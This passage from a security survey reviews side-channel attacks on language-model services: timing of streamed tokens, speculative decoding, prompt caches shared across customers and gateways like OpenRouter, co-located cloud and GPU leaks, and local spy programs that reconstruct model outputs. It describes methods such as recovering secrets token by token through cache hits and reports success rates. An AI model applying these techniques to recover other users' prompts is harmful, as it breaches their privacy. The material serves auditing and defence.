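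Zhang and colleagues also studied models that sort a text into one of two classes and then explain their choice. A model may give longer explanations for one class than for the other. An observer who knew the exact token counts could correctly guess the choice made by Google's Gemma 2 model 63% to 67% of the time, averaged over 12 tasks. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points when the examples in the operator's prompt also had longer explanations for the class that the model tended to explain at length.

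The team then timed OpenAI's GPT-4o over the internet and identified the class 74.7% of the time. The prompts contained these unbalanced examples, which make an application leak more than usual. GPT-4o's response time also correlated much more weakly with the length of its answers, at 0.37. Most of the noise came from OpenAI's servers. Excluding extreme values, the network delay varied by about 30%, while the time per token varied by more than a factor of two.

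To correct for this, the observer sent its own requests every minute from another network in the same city and measured how fast the service was running. This helped by about 6 points on one of the five days and helped little when the load was steady.

### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a large model checks them, so the pauses in a streamed answer show how predictable the text is. If the large model accepts five drafted tokens, the server can send them almost together, but if it rejects the first, the server has to draft again from that point.

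Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, tested what a path observer can learn from these pauses. They first ran open models on their own server with several speed-up methods of this kind, and put the user on a separate cloud machine. The observer could nearly always tell a request for the first 50 numbers in order from a request for 50 random numbers. This pair is very easy to tell apart because a small model can count but cannot predict random numbers. After several rounds of questions and answers, the observer could also tell medical conversations from programming ones 89.5% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the method.

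Carlini and Nasr next tested OpenAI's models. GPT-4 answered easy and hard questions equally fast in June 2023, but the version released in April 2024 answered easy ones twice as fast as hard ones. After sending 500 queries of its own, the observer could distinguish the two number requests to GPT-3.5 with 94.7% accuracy. The same method succeeded less than 30% of the time on the ChatGPT website, so they replaced it with a neural network that used packet sizes as well as times. From a single message, the network could tell medical questions from programming questions about 80% of the time and pick the right language out of ten almost half the time.

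For Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, the observer at first distinguished the two requests only 60% of the time. The server sometimes put several tokens into one packet, so the pauses no longer lined up with the tokens. The observer could infer the number of tokens in each packet from its size, and after correcting for this was right every time. Hiding the packet sizes would probably have pushed the accuracy back towards 60%. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, classifies such leaks in speculative decoding as traffic analysis, which may use elapsed time but also relies on other signals.

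An observer also has to keep its training examples up to date. Carlini and Nasr trained their attack on the first day and repeated it for a month. It kept working on Claude, declined slowly on GPT-4, and was no better than guessing on GPT-3.5 near the end of the month, perhaps because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. All these figures describe services as they were in 2024, so they do not show how much any current service leaks.

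Carlini and Nasr also considered an observer who can add text to the user's prompts. For example, a company might offer a research tool that sends its users' questions to another firm's model. The company cannot read the question or the answer, but it can add instructions and time the reply. The additions let the observer collect many timings about one secret, as the malicious web page does. On open models, Carlini and Nasr used 100 different additions to identify which of 1,000 known questions a user had asked. They did not demonstrate this on commercial services.

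### Where each clock was

The table compares who could take the timings in each study and what stood between the clock and the model.

| Study | Who measures | Where the clock was | Other customers' load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akinsanya and Brennan | Observer on the victim's network | Local network, then 700 miles away | None |
| Biton and colleagues | Customer, on its own requests | On the server, with one test over a virtual private network | None described |
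| Asher and colleagues | Customer, on its own requests | Described as remote, with no network details | None described |
| Zhang and colleagues, *Time Will Tell* | Path observer with its own account | On the server, Ohio to Oregon, and over the internet to OpenAI | None for open models, real for GPT-4o |
| Carlini and Nasr | Path observer with its own account | Between cloud machines, and over the internet to OpenAI and Anthropic | None described for open models, real for the others |

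Only the tests on OpenAI's and Anthropic's services ran under the load of a busy commercial system. The other results are closer to what an adversary could achieve on a quiet server.

### What older timing attacks imply for model servers

In *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical*, Brumley and Boneh (2003) recovered a web server's private encryption key by timing its responses across a campus network, with three routers between the attacking machine and the server. The server answered each query with only an error message, but its response time depended slightly on the key. The attack took about a million queries and two hours. Until then, many engineers had believed that timing attacks could not work on an ordinary web server because the machine's other work would hide the timing differences.

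*Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks* (Crosby, Riedi and Wallach, 2007) measured how small a timing difference a remote adversary could detect. With suitable filtering, the limit was 15 to 100 microseconds across the internet and about 100 nanoseconds on a local network. *Web Timing Attacks Made Practical* (Morgan and Morgan, 2015) reports that the best test compared the faster replies in each group. This makes sense because congestion can only delay a reply, so the fastest replies contain the least noise.

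In 2020 Van Goethem and colleagues found a way to avoid almost all network noise. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) describes how the adversary sends two requests at the same time and looks only at which answer comes back first. Both requests meet the same conditions on the way, so the order of the answers depends on the server. Earlier attacks could need thousands or millions of measurements to learn a single bit, according to InfoconDB's summary of their talk, *timeless timing attacks*. The new method was about as accurate as a clock on the server itself.

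Limited timing precision over a network matters much less for attacks on language models than it did for attacks on encryption keys, because a translation that takes half a second longer is easy to detect from another continent. It still matters for leaks as small as FeatureBleed's, whose gaps of 7 to 10 microseconds are smaller than those Crosby and colleagues could resolve over the internet.

Waiting time at the server is a more serious obstacle. In Bozzolan and colleagues' model, requests share one server equally, and the average response time is

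average response time = service time / (1 − load)

At 40% load, a request takes about 1.7 times as long as it would alone, and at 70% about 3.3 times. The time difference between two kinds of request grows by the same factor, but the timings also vary more. Researchers timed pages for logged-in and logged-out users on their own copy of WordPress, a program for running websites. At 40% load, 100 timings separated the two groups better than 16 did. At 70%, the groups overlapped heavily even with 100 timings.

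They also tested the attack on 13 popular websites, making 208 attempts to tell whether a user was logged in. Their method was right 132 times, wrong 32 times and undecided 44 times. An earlier method that does not model the load was right 95 times, wrong 10 times and undecided 103 times. Modelling the load produced more answers, but a larger share of them were wrong (20% instead of 10%).

A model server doesn't follow this formula exactly, because it groups requests into batches instead of giving each an equal share of one processor, but the general effect is probably similar. Repeating the request many times, as Brumley and Boneh did, still works for an adversary that times its own requests, and that adversary can also wait until the server is less busy. An adversary watching another person's request has to accept whatever load the server has at that moment.

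Racing two requests would probably help less on a model server than on a web server. The scheduler may send them to different GPUs or batch them together, so the order of the responses depends partly on the scheduling. The adversary must also send both requests, so the method cannot be used on another user's upload.

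## Another customer of the same service: shared prompt caches

Customers who time their own requests may learn about a service's model or its stored records, but they usually learn nothing about what other customers typed unless the service shares a prompt cache between customers. With a shared cache, if a customer's prompt begins with the same long text as another customer's earlier one, the server reuses its stored results and responds faster. A customer who notices the faster response can conclude that someone else recently sent that text.

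Caching can save a lot of time. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) timed a 7-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A100 GPU, using prompts that shared their first 2,119 tokens. The first piece of the answer took 149.6 ms when the cache was empty and 32.8 ms when it held the shared text. Even with 40 ms of random noise, an observer would be able to tell the two cases apart from a single timing about 93% of the time.

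Some services make timing unnecessary. Providers charge less for cached tokens, so their replies often state how many there were.

The adversary needs only an ordinary account. The victim can be in another country and may already have gone offline. But both accounts must use the same cache, and the victim's text must still be in it. According to the provider documentation that Sun and Xiao reviewed, services keep cached text for about five minutes to 24 hours.

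The adversary's prompt must also match the victim's from the first token, usually for a long stretch. OpenRouter's guide *Prompt Caching* lists a minimum of 1,024 tokens for OpenAI's models and 4,096 for several of Anthropic's. These minimums protect short questions that open a new chat, but not AI agents' requests, which begin with long instructions that are often public. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) checked 17 public sets of instructions for the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and all were longer than 1,024 tokens. An adversary can copy those instructions and append its guess about the private text that follows.

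### Three things a cache can reveal

Anyone with two accounts can test whether they share a cache by sending random text from one, sending the same text from the other, and checking whether the second request hits the cache. The test uses no one else's data and shows only that a leak is possible.

A more harmful attack tests whether somebody recently sent a particular text that the adversary already has. If the signal is clear, one request per text is enough. A competitor could confirm that a confidential set of instructions is in use, or that someone's assistant has read a certain contract. A person holding a supposedly leaked prompt could check whether it is genuine. The result doesn't identify the customer, as Sun and colleagues note, but it comes close if only a few customers share the cache.

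The hardest task is to recover text that the adversary does not have. The server matches prompts from the beginning, so each correct guess lengthens the match and the adversary can guess one piece at a time. Suppose a secret consists of 12 words from a list of 2,048. Guessing all the words at once could take 2,048<sup>12</sup> attempts, or about 5 × 10<sup>39</sup>. Guessing one word at a time takes at most 12 × 2,048 = 24,576 attempts.

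This shortcut works only if the server reveals when a match grows by a single token. By default, vLLM stores text in blocks of 16 tokens, so an adversary sees a change only after guessing a whole block correctly. Addagada calculates that a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>83</sup> different blocks. Real text is predictable, which leaves far fewer plausible blocks to try, but guessing 16 unknown tokens of free text at once is still infeasible in most cases.

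Blocks protect forms and templates much less. If an application always sends "Show transactions for account … in …", an adversary who knows the wording only has to guess the account number and the month. An eight-digit account number has 10<sup>8</sup> possible values, or between 10<sup>4</sup> and 10<sup>6</sup> if the adversary knows which branch issued it. Checking one account number takes a single request, whatever the block size.

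Pennas and colleagues estimated how guessable the private parts of real prompts are. In ShareGPT, a large collection of chat logs, an automatic tool flagged personal information in 24.3% of prompts, and a language model could fill in the hidden details in 22.8% of those. In another collection, UltraChat, the model succeeded in 52.5% of the flagged prompts. These figures don't measure the success of an attack on a cache. The tool also flags names, places and dates, some of which may not be private.

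### Laboratory attacks

Researchers recovered unknown text on servers they controlled before anyone had widely audited commercial services. The table gives the number of requests each attack needed, according to Sun and Xiao's summary.

| Attack | What the adversary observes | What it recovers | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptPeek | The order in which its own requests finish | Unknown text, token by token | Batches of filler requests around the guesses, each too big for the server to run at once |
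| Early Bird | Time to first token | System prompts, and content held in semantic caches | About 113 per token |
| InputSnatch | Time to process the prompt | Missing fields in a known template | 300 to 600 to learn the service's timings, then more for each field |

PromptPeek, which Wu and colleagues presented in 2025, exploits both the cache and the scheduler. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security in hosted models, explains that the attack combines cache sharing in vLLM and SGLang (another program for serving models) with the rules by which they order requests. Some servers process the prompt with the longest cached match first, so a correct guess moves ahead in the queue.

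Song and colleagues described the second attack in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024). They also tested semantic caches, which store finished answers and return them when a new question is similar enough to an old one. Their attack trains a model to propose likely next tokens, which reduces the number of guesses. According to Gu and colleagues, the attack in the 2024 preprint needed more than 200 measurements per token, and they doubted that it threatened real services. It ran without network delays, relied on knowing what kind of prompts to expect, and cleared the cache between measurements, which an ordinary customer cannot do. Addagada adds that vLLM has since removed the single-token blocks the attack depended on.

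*InputSnatch* (2024) starts from a template, such as a medical form with blanks. According to Addagada, it recovered the disease name 62% of the time under realistic limits on time and requests, but symptom descriptions only 13.5% of the time. Disease names come from a short list, while patients can describe symptoms in many ways.

### An audit of 17 commercial services

In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested whether commercial services shared caches between customers (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). They sent two kinds of request from one of their own accounts. The first began with text that their second account had just sent, and the other contained fresh random text, which could not be in any cache. If the service shared its cache between the accounts, replies to the first kind should have been faster.

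The prompts consisted of 5,000 random letters, and the researchers took 250 timings of each kind. They first checked whether a service cached anything for a single user, then whether two members of one organisation shared a cache, and finally whether strangers did. The maximum cost per test ranged from $1.69 to $8.44.

The researchers called a result positive only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tries. Their statistical test finds the cutoff time that best separates the two sets of replies, then measures the gap between the fractions of each set that are faster than the cutoff. This gap is also the advantage of an adversary who answers "cached" whenever a reply is faster than the cutoff. With 250 timings of each kind, the gap must reach about 0.27 for a positive result. A service with a weaker leak would probably pass the audit, so a negative result does not prove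 that customers have separate caches.

Gu and colleagues found caching at 8 of the 17 providers, and sharing between strangers at 7 of them.

| Provider | Model | Widest sharing found | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 0.80 |
| Deep Infra | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.84 |
| Fireworks | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.77 |
| Lepton | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.71 |
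| OpenAI | text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 0.78 |
| Perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.90 |
| Replicate | Llama 3 8B | All customers | 1.00 (server's clock) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | One organisation | 0.84 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | One organisation | 0.79 |

Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing scores 0.5 here, and a perfect method scores 1. The figures are based on times measured by the customer's own clock, except at Replicate, where the researchers used a time included in the server's replies.

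The strength of the leak varied more than the table suggests. At OpenAI and Azure, the researchers detected sharing in the embedding model (which turns text into numbers for search) only after the first account had sent the same prompt 25 times. A victim who sent a document once would have been much harder to detect there. The researchers suspect that these services spread requests over many servers with separate caches. At the Llama services they examined further, prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more were easy to distinguish, but accuracy fell towards chance as prompts became very short.

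Timing alone can miss prompt caching. DeepSeek's replies reported cached tokens, but the researchers found no difference in response time. The token counts confirmed DeepSeek's statement that it kept each user's cache separate.

The audit also revealed that OpenAI's embedding model processes text in one direction, a design detail that OpenAI had not published. The model reused computation for prompts that began alike but ended differently, which is possible only with this design.

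Gu and colleagues also tried to recover unknown text and failed. They could not reliably detect one additional cached token, and a single wrong guess invalidates all later ones. Repeating a measurement did not help much either, because the first attempt caches the guess. They did not rule out better attacks, particularly on prompts that insert personal details into a known template.

They reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper appeared.

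### Sharing through a gateway

A year later, Fahey tested OpenRouter and found that customers of the gateway could share cached prompts. CacheProbe, which appeared in May 2026, covers six scenarios at each of three providers: direct access, access through OpenRouter, and access through OpenRouter with the customer's own provider keys, each with one account and with two. Between 12 November and 8 December 2025, Fahey collected 250 pairs of timings per scenario at each provider, for a total of about 9,000 requests. Each pair compared a fresh random prompt with one that shared its first 3,891 of 4,096 tokens with an earlier prompt.

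The table shows the scenarios in which the earlier prompt came from a different account.

| Provider and model | Called directly | Through OpenRouter | Through OpenRouter with own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq, gpt-oss-20b | No sharing found | Sharing in 100% of requests, by reported token counts | No sharing found |
| Fireworks, Qwen3 8B | No sharing found | Sharing, by timing (p = 4.08 × 10<sup>−15</sup>) | No sharing found |
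| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | No sharing found | Sharing in 4.8% of requests, by reported token counts | No sharing found |

The direct result for Fireworks suggests that the service had changed since the 2024 audit, when unrelated customers shared its cache, although the two studies tested different models.

The p-value at Fireworks is the probability of a timing difference at least this large if the accounts were in fact separate, so sharing is almost certain. But the p-value is a poor measure of how much one request reveals. With 250 timings of each kind, it corresponds to a gap of about 0.36 between the two distributions. If both kinds were equally likely, an adversary with one timing would guess its kind correctly roughly 68% of the time.

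OpenAI's 4.8% is 12 of 250 requests, which did not meet Fahey's rule for token counts because the rule required more than half the requests to show sharing. But two random prompts of this length would never match by accident, so even 12 matches are evidence that the accounts were not fully separate.

Fahey reports the negative results inconsistently. The text gives p-values from 0.13 to 0.69 for direct calls from different accounts, but the results table lists 0.0083 for Groq. All of these values are far above the threshold of 10<sup>−8</sup>, and Groq's token counts showed no sharing either, so the conclusion stands. At Fireworks, however, only timing indicates that direct accounts did not share a cache, and a weak leak could have gone unnoticed.

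Fahey first contacted OpenRouter on 14 November 2025 and sent a draft in December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not respond after Fahey granted access.

### Whether the gateway has changed

In the summer of 2026, Sun and colleagues, two of whom wrote *Where the Savings Go*, repeated the comparison on one OpenRouter route and found the same behaviour. Accounts shared cached text in all five trials with OpenRouter's credentials and in none of five with separate provider keys. This rules out the explanation that the provider was sharing one cache among all its customers.

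The study then examined 28 commercial models that were among OpenRouter's most used in the week of 26 July to 1 August. Twelve showed cache sharing on at least one route, one showed none, eleven gave no clear result, and four were not tested. The 12 models with sharing carried about a third of the traffic to the 28. Each result came from a single pair of accounts, and OpenRouter may send another pair to a different part of its credential pool, so the results don't show what share of customers is exposed.

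As of June 2026, OpenRouter's guide explained that the gateway tries to save customers money by remembering which provider served an account's conversation and sending later requests there. Every reply includes a count of cached tokens. The guide did not say whether providers keep one customer's cached text separate from another's.

Other gateways besides OpenRouter can have this problem. Sun and colleagues ran five open-source gateways with two customers on one provider credential, and all five allowed cache sharing between the customers at both OpenAI and Anthropic. None assigned each customer a separate credential by default. Three chose a credential anew for each request, so a customer's text could eventually enter the cache of every credential the gateway held.

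Using more credentials keeps a gateway's customers apart only if the provider gives those credentials separate caches. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and creates additional organisations only on request. Anthropic separates them by workspace but allows at most 100 workspaces per organisation. A gateway with one Anthropic organisation and 1,000 customers has to put some customers in the same workspace, where they share a cache, unless they bring their own keys.

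### Recovering unknown text through a gateway

Sun and colleagues also went further with unknown text than Gu and colleagues had. On a commercial relay that offered a Grok model, they recovered an eight-word secret that they had sent from a second account. The relay's cached-token counts were precise enough to show when a match grew by one token. To tell the victim account's text from their own cached guesses, they compared each result with a control in which the victim account had sent nothing.

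The attack recovered all eight words of the secret, but under very favourable conditions. Each word was one of four known possibilities, so the secret had 4<sup>8</sup> = 65,536 possible values. The experiment took 258 requests, half of them for the control. Two runs with eight possibilities per word stopped early because one reply in each was missing the cached beginning.

By their calculation, the same procedure would need 98,370 requests to recover eight words from a list of 2,048. At one request per second, that would take about 27 hours, longer than providers say they keep cached text. Not all models report precise token counts, either. Of 11 Grok models on the same relay, only one consistently reported counts in single-token steps, and two rounded to blocks of 128. Sun and colleagues found no commercial setting in which they could reliably recover arbitrary text, so checking for a known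 document remains the more realistic threat.

### Savings that reach other requests

All these timing attacks measure how quickly the server answers the guess itself. Pennas and colleagues showed that queueing on a busy server can hide the speedup from a cache hit. Sun and Xiao found that queueing protects customers less than this suggests, because a cache hit also speeds up the requests waiting behind it.

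Servers such as vLLM work in steps and process a limited number of tokens in each, for example 2,048. Requests normally wait in order of arrival, so if the cache saves 1,024 tokens of work on one request, every request behind it moves forward by the full 1,024 tokens. On an idle server, such a hit made each of the next 16 requests finish 68 to 69 ms earlier. An adversary can therefore measure the saving through its own requests in the queue.

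A small cache hit can have a large effect on timing. The server releases results at the end of a step, so 16 extra tokens can push the last of a request's work into the next step, which takes about 156 ms. In this case, the guess's own response time gave an advantage of only 0.07, while the requests behind it gave 0.987.

Sun and Xiao tested the attack under load by replaying recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud on one server with an Nvidia L40S GPU. Half load, meaning half the request rate that saturates the server, was only two to three requests per second. At up to half load, a single attempt had an advantage of at least 0.98 for known texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. Using only the response time of the guess gave an advantage between −0.03 and 0.19 for a 1,024-token text at a quarter or half load.

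Each attempt used about 17,000 to 22,000 input tokens and took 20 requests for the longest of these texts and 176 for the shortest. Results were weaker in other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Length of known text | Advantage at a quarter of capacity | Advantage at half of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers, matching prompts sent to the same one | 1,024 tokens | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Four servers, matching prompts sent to the same one | 1,024 tokens | 0.71 | 0.60 |
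| Four servers, requests sent to each in turn | 1,024 tokens | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| One server with an H100 GPU | 4,096 tokens | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| One server with a 70-billion-parameter model | 4,096 tokens | 0.98 | 0.44 |

When the service sends requests to each server in turn, it hinders the adversary, whose guess usually reaches a server that never saw the victim's text. Honest customers lose the benefit of the cache for the same reason. An adversary that sent a guess to each of the four servers raised its advantage to 0.41 at a quarter of capacity and 0.34 at half.

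At three-quarters of the single server's capacity, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. When the attack failed at this load, it was mainly because the server had already deleted the victim's text to make room. A provider that promises to keep cached text for a fixed time would remove some of this accidental protection. Above about 90% of capacity, the combined traffic overloaded the server.

Sun and Xiao also tested an assistant that retrieves passages before answering. The assistant held 429 passages from Wikipedia, and the adversary had to pick which of four the victim's question had retrieved first. The adversary was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% at half load, compared with 25% for guessing. Although the passages are public, learning which one was retrieved can reveal what the victim asked about. In this test, the adversary knew when the victim was asking.

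The attack can only check for text that the adversary already has, and Sun and Xiao ran it only on their own servers. Commercial providers do not normally publish their step sizes or how they distribute requests, so Sun and Xiao's figures do not show how well the attack would work against a particular company. The attack also fails if the adversary's account cannot reach the victim's cached text, so the first thing to check is which accounts share each cache.

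### What providers say about who shares a cache

Providers describe these boundaries in their documentation. The table combines the summaries by Sun and colleagues, who consulted the documentation in August 2026, and by Sun and Xiao, who consulted it in October.

| Service | Who can share a cache | How caching starts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Members of one organisation | Automatically |
| Anthropic, called directly | Members of one workspace | When the request asks for it |
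| Anthropic, through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | Members of one organisation | When the request asks for it |
| Google Gemini | Users of one project | Automatically, or when the customer creates a stored cache |
| Fireworks, a host of open-weight models | Users of one account | Not covered in either summary |

Anthropic shares prompt caches less widely among its direct customers than it did in 2024, when Gu and colleagues found sharing across an organisation, as the documentation described. Fireworks says it separates accounts' caches because of timing attacks. Sun and colleagues found no sharing between customers in any valid test of Gemini's automatic cache.

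Other statements by providers are easy to misread. In *Gemini API Implicit Caching Behavior*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user asked whether text from one request could appear in the answer to another. The reply was that caching cannot leak prompt data between requests, because it reuses results only for identical text. That answers the user's question but not whether a faster response reveals that someone else sent the same text.

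OpenAI may also report zero cached tokens when the server has reused earlier work. Customers can attach a key to a request to influence how the cache handles it, and OpenAI's documentation notes that a changed key can lead to a reported cache miss "without a physical cache miss". An auditor who sees a count of zero should therefore time the replies as well.

An organisation or account can also include people who should not learn about one another. A company may run a public chatbot for thousands of users through one OpenAI organisation, which puts them all inside the same boundary. The company's instructions come first in every prompt, so a user's question can match only another question typed after the same instructions. Users may not see the token counts, but they can still time the replies.

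## Another program on the same machine

Unlike a fellow tenant, who learns about other customers only from the answers to its own requests, a co-located adversary can also observe the hardware it shares with the victim. The most useful part is usually the processor cache, a small, fast memory on the chip that holds recently used data and is separate from the prompt cache. The operating system stops one program from reading another's memory, but all programs compete for space in the processor cache. By timing its own memory accesses, a program can often tell which parts of the cache another program has just used.

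Papers tend to call all such adversaries "co-located", although they share different things with the victim and reach their positions in different ways.

| Adversary | What it shares with the victim | What it may learn | What the position costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's program on the same cloud host | The processor's largest cache, memory chips, sometimes the links between GPUs | Cryptographic keys, in the attacks that researchers have carried out | About $25 on some services, plus the work of recognising the victim |
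| An ordinary program on the user's own device, where a model runs locally | All processor caches, files that both programs may open, the GPU | Answers, and sometimes prompts | Persuading the user to install it |
| The operator of the host, or an intruder with full control | Everything | The readable text, unless the hardware encrypts memory | Nothing for the operator, a break-in for the intruder |

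### Getting onto the right cloud host

Cloud companies divide each physical machine, or host, among several customers. A customer may rent a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, or a container, a lighter package for a single program. The cloud company chooses the host, so an attacker needs luck or repeated attempts to share a host with a particular victim.

*Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009) was the first study to measure how much effort an attacker needs to get onto the same machine as a target in a public cloud. On Amazon's EC2, internal network addresses revealed roughly where a target was running. By launching virtual machines with settings that matched the target's, an attacker had a 40% chance of reaching its host for a few dollars.

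Private networks have since made such address-based methods much less useful, and data centres have grown. But function services, which start copies of a customer's small program as requests arrive, have made it cheap again to share a machine with a victim. Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Everywhere All at Once*, found that Google's Cloud Run spreads a program over many hosts when demand for it rises suddenly. In the largest data centre they tested, they counted at least 1,702 hosts and occupied 904 of them at once for about $23. Across three American data centres, they always shared a host with at least one copy of the victim's program, and they shared hosts with between 61% and 100% of all its copies.

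Experiments on Microsoft's Azure Functions had a similar result. In *Bit of a Close Talker*, Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) tried five times to run a program on the same machine as a chosen target, and succeeded every time. Their 64 small applications covered 230 hosts on average, and all their Azure experiments together cost less than $25.

Shao and colleagues owned both the attacker's and the victim's accounts, and the victim's program reported which host it was on. A real attacker would need another way to recognise the victim. A customer can avoid sharing a machine with strangers by renting a whole host, but Shao and colleagues put the cheapest at $323 a month from Amazon and $444 from Microsoft. The same workload of 30 million requests a year would cost $17 and $33 on the companies' function services.

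These experiments do not show that a stranger can reach the hosts that run ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Outsiders probably run few programs there, because a large model usually occupies every GPU in a server and leaves little to rent out. This is an inference from economics, so a buyer should ask the provider to confirm it. A company's own chatbot software may be more vulnerable. It is often an ordinary web program that handles prompts in readable form, and it may well run on a function service.

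### What a stranger can read once there

*Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the Cloud Run study by the same team, demonstrates an attack on a container running signing software with a known weakness. Each signature uses a secret one-time number, and anyone who learns enough of these numbers can work out the signing key. Once on the same host, the attacker recovered a median of 81% of the numbers' bits in about 19 seconds.

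The attack used the last-level cache, which all the cores of a processor share. Cloud companies generally block two easier routes by not running two customers' programs on the same core at the same time and not letting customers share identical pages of memory. The processor-cache attacks on local language models described below each need at least one of these routes, so they don't work on a cloud that enforces both rules.

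Amazon's security documentation dismissed last-level cache attacks as impractical, and *From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), by the Cloud Run team, still described cloud vendors as sceptical. The team's experiment is a good answer to that scepticism for cryptographic keys, but it does not show that a neighbour could read a chat. Signing software repeats a secret-dependent step at regular intervals, which an attacker can find among the noise, whereas a language model looks up each new word once.

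GPUs can also leak information between virtual machines. *NVBleed* (2025) examines the fast links that connect several Nvidia GPUs in one server. One virtual machine could read traffic counters that also reflected another's activity, and this was enough to identify which 3D character the other machine was drawing. The researchers rented a four-GPU machine from Google and divided it into two virtual machines themselves, so the experiment demonstrates a property of the hardware but does not show whether Google would ever place two customers on linked GPUs.

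A more serious attack reads the neighbour's memory directly. In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues combined a processor flaw from 2018, which cloud companies had already mitigated, with a common code pattern that was harmless by itself. On Google's cloud, this let one virtual machine read any byte of another's memory. The attack took about 15 hours on average to find and copy a web server's private TLS key. It could also have read prompts held in that memory.

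Hertogh and colleagues ran the attack with permission on hosts that held only their own virtual machines. Google and Amazon confirmed that hosts shared by several customers use the same hardware and software as the test hosts. On Amazon's cloud, additional defences limited the attack to harmless data about the host. The flaw affects only older Intel processors, and both companies have since installed a fix. However, the attack worked seven years after the industry considered the flaw dealt with.

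### An ordinary program on the user's own device

Many people run a language model on their own computer so that their text never leaves it. This removes the path observer and the fellow tenant, but every program the user installs, such as a game or a plug-in for a code editor, then shares a machine with the model. An attack by one of these programs would count as "local" under CVSS.

*I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a spy program that needs no special permissions and never sends the model a request. To process a token, a model first looks up that token's row in a large table. The table is part of the model file, and if the spy opens the same file, the operating system may keep a single copy in memory for both programs. The spy can then use the processor cache to detect which rows the model has just read, and therefore which tokens it is processing.

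Answers are easier to recover than prompts because the model produces their tokens one after another. It processes a prompt's tokens together, in a scrambled order, so Gao and colleagues trained a language model to reorder them using the answer. The average edit distance from the original (roughly the share of the text that would need correcting) was 5.2% for recovered answers and 17.3% for recovered prompts. Both scored about 98% for similarity of meaning.

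The attack depends on the table lookup running on the main processor, which Gao and colleagues describe as the default in popular software. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, note that the lookup stays on the GPU when the whole model fits there, which they say is common. The attack may therefore work on a laptop with a small GPU but not on a desktop with a large one.

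Weiss and colleagues looked for a leak that doesn't depend on where the model runs. Every token leaves the model as a number, and the main processor has to look up the matching piece of text. Their spy shares a processor core with the model server, which is possible on processors that run two tasks per core, and watches which of 64 sections of the core's smallest cache each lookup touches. Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini model has about 32,000 tokens, so on average 500 of them fall into each section:

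32,000 tokens / 64 sections = 500 tokens per section

A single observation therefore identified the right token less than 1% of the time. A sequence of observations is far more informative, because most combinations of candidate tokens make no sense as sentences. A language model picked the most plausible text, as in the 2024 attack on packet sizes, which had the same lead author.

The spy first has to learn which tokens touch which sections. It sends its own requests to the local model, which many model servers allow any program on the computer to do. Weiss and colleagues needed about 250 unusual requests, which took six minutes, or about 7,650 ordinary ones, which took three hours. If the model server restarts, the spy has to learn this again.

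In laboratory tests on general and medical conversations, the attack succeeded on 57% to 93% of complete answers. The table shows how the results for the first 32 tokens of Phi-3-mini's general answers changed with the conditions.

| Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Desktop with an 11th-generation Intel processor | 61.6% |
| Older laptop | 57.5% |
| Newer machine with a 13th-generation Intel processor | 38.4% |
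| Live agent (OpenClaw) answering requests | 30.1% |

The last figure is the best guide to real use because it comes from a live test, in which the spy program had to follow an agent as it wrote. For the other figures, Weiss and colleagues recorded the cache while the lookup routine processed individual tokens, then matched the recordings to existing text.

Even the 30% figure may be too high, because an attempt counted as a success if another language model judged the two texts equivalent, and that model accepted some poor matches. One original answer explained that fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome share symptoms such as fatigue and sleep problems. The reconstruction attributed the same symptoms to "cyanobacteria and fungi" and still counted as a success, although an eavesdropper would have learned only the symptoms and not the illnesses.

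Other attacks on local models need rarer conditions. According to Weiss and colleagues, *Spill the Beans* (2025) partly recovered secret access keys from a model's tokens, but only where the user had turned on non-default memory sharing between the processor and GPU. Another attack works only on mixture-of-experts models, which use different parts of the network for different inputs.

In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. These chips did not clear a fast working memory between programs, so one program could read data that another had left there. The researchers used the flaw to reconstruct the answers of a chatbot running on the same machine. Clearing the memory between programs removes the leak, and the manufacturers began issuing fixes.

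On many desktop systems, an ordinary program can also open the user's files. If the chat application saves its history there without encryption, a spying program can copy the conversations without using these attacks.

### Laboratory clocks on shared servers

Some studies assume an adversary on the same server as the model but take their measurements from a better position than that adversary would have. For example, in *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2022) found that one operation in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, took different amounts of time on different pictures. An extended version, *Whispering MLaaS*, appeared in 2023.

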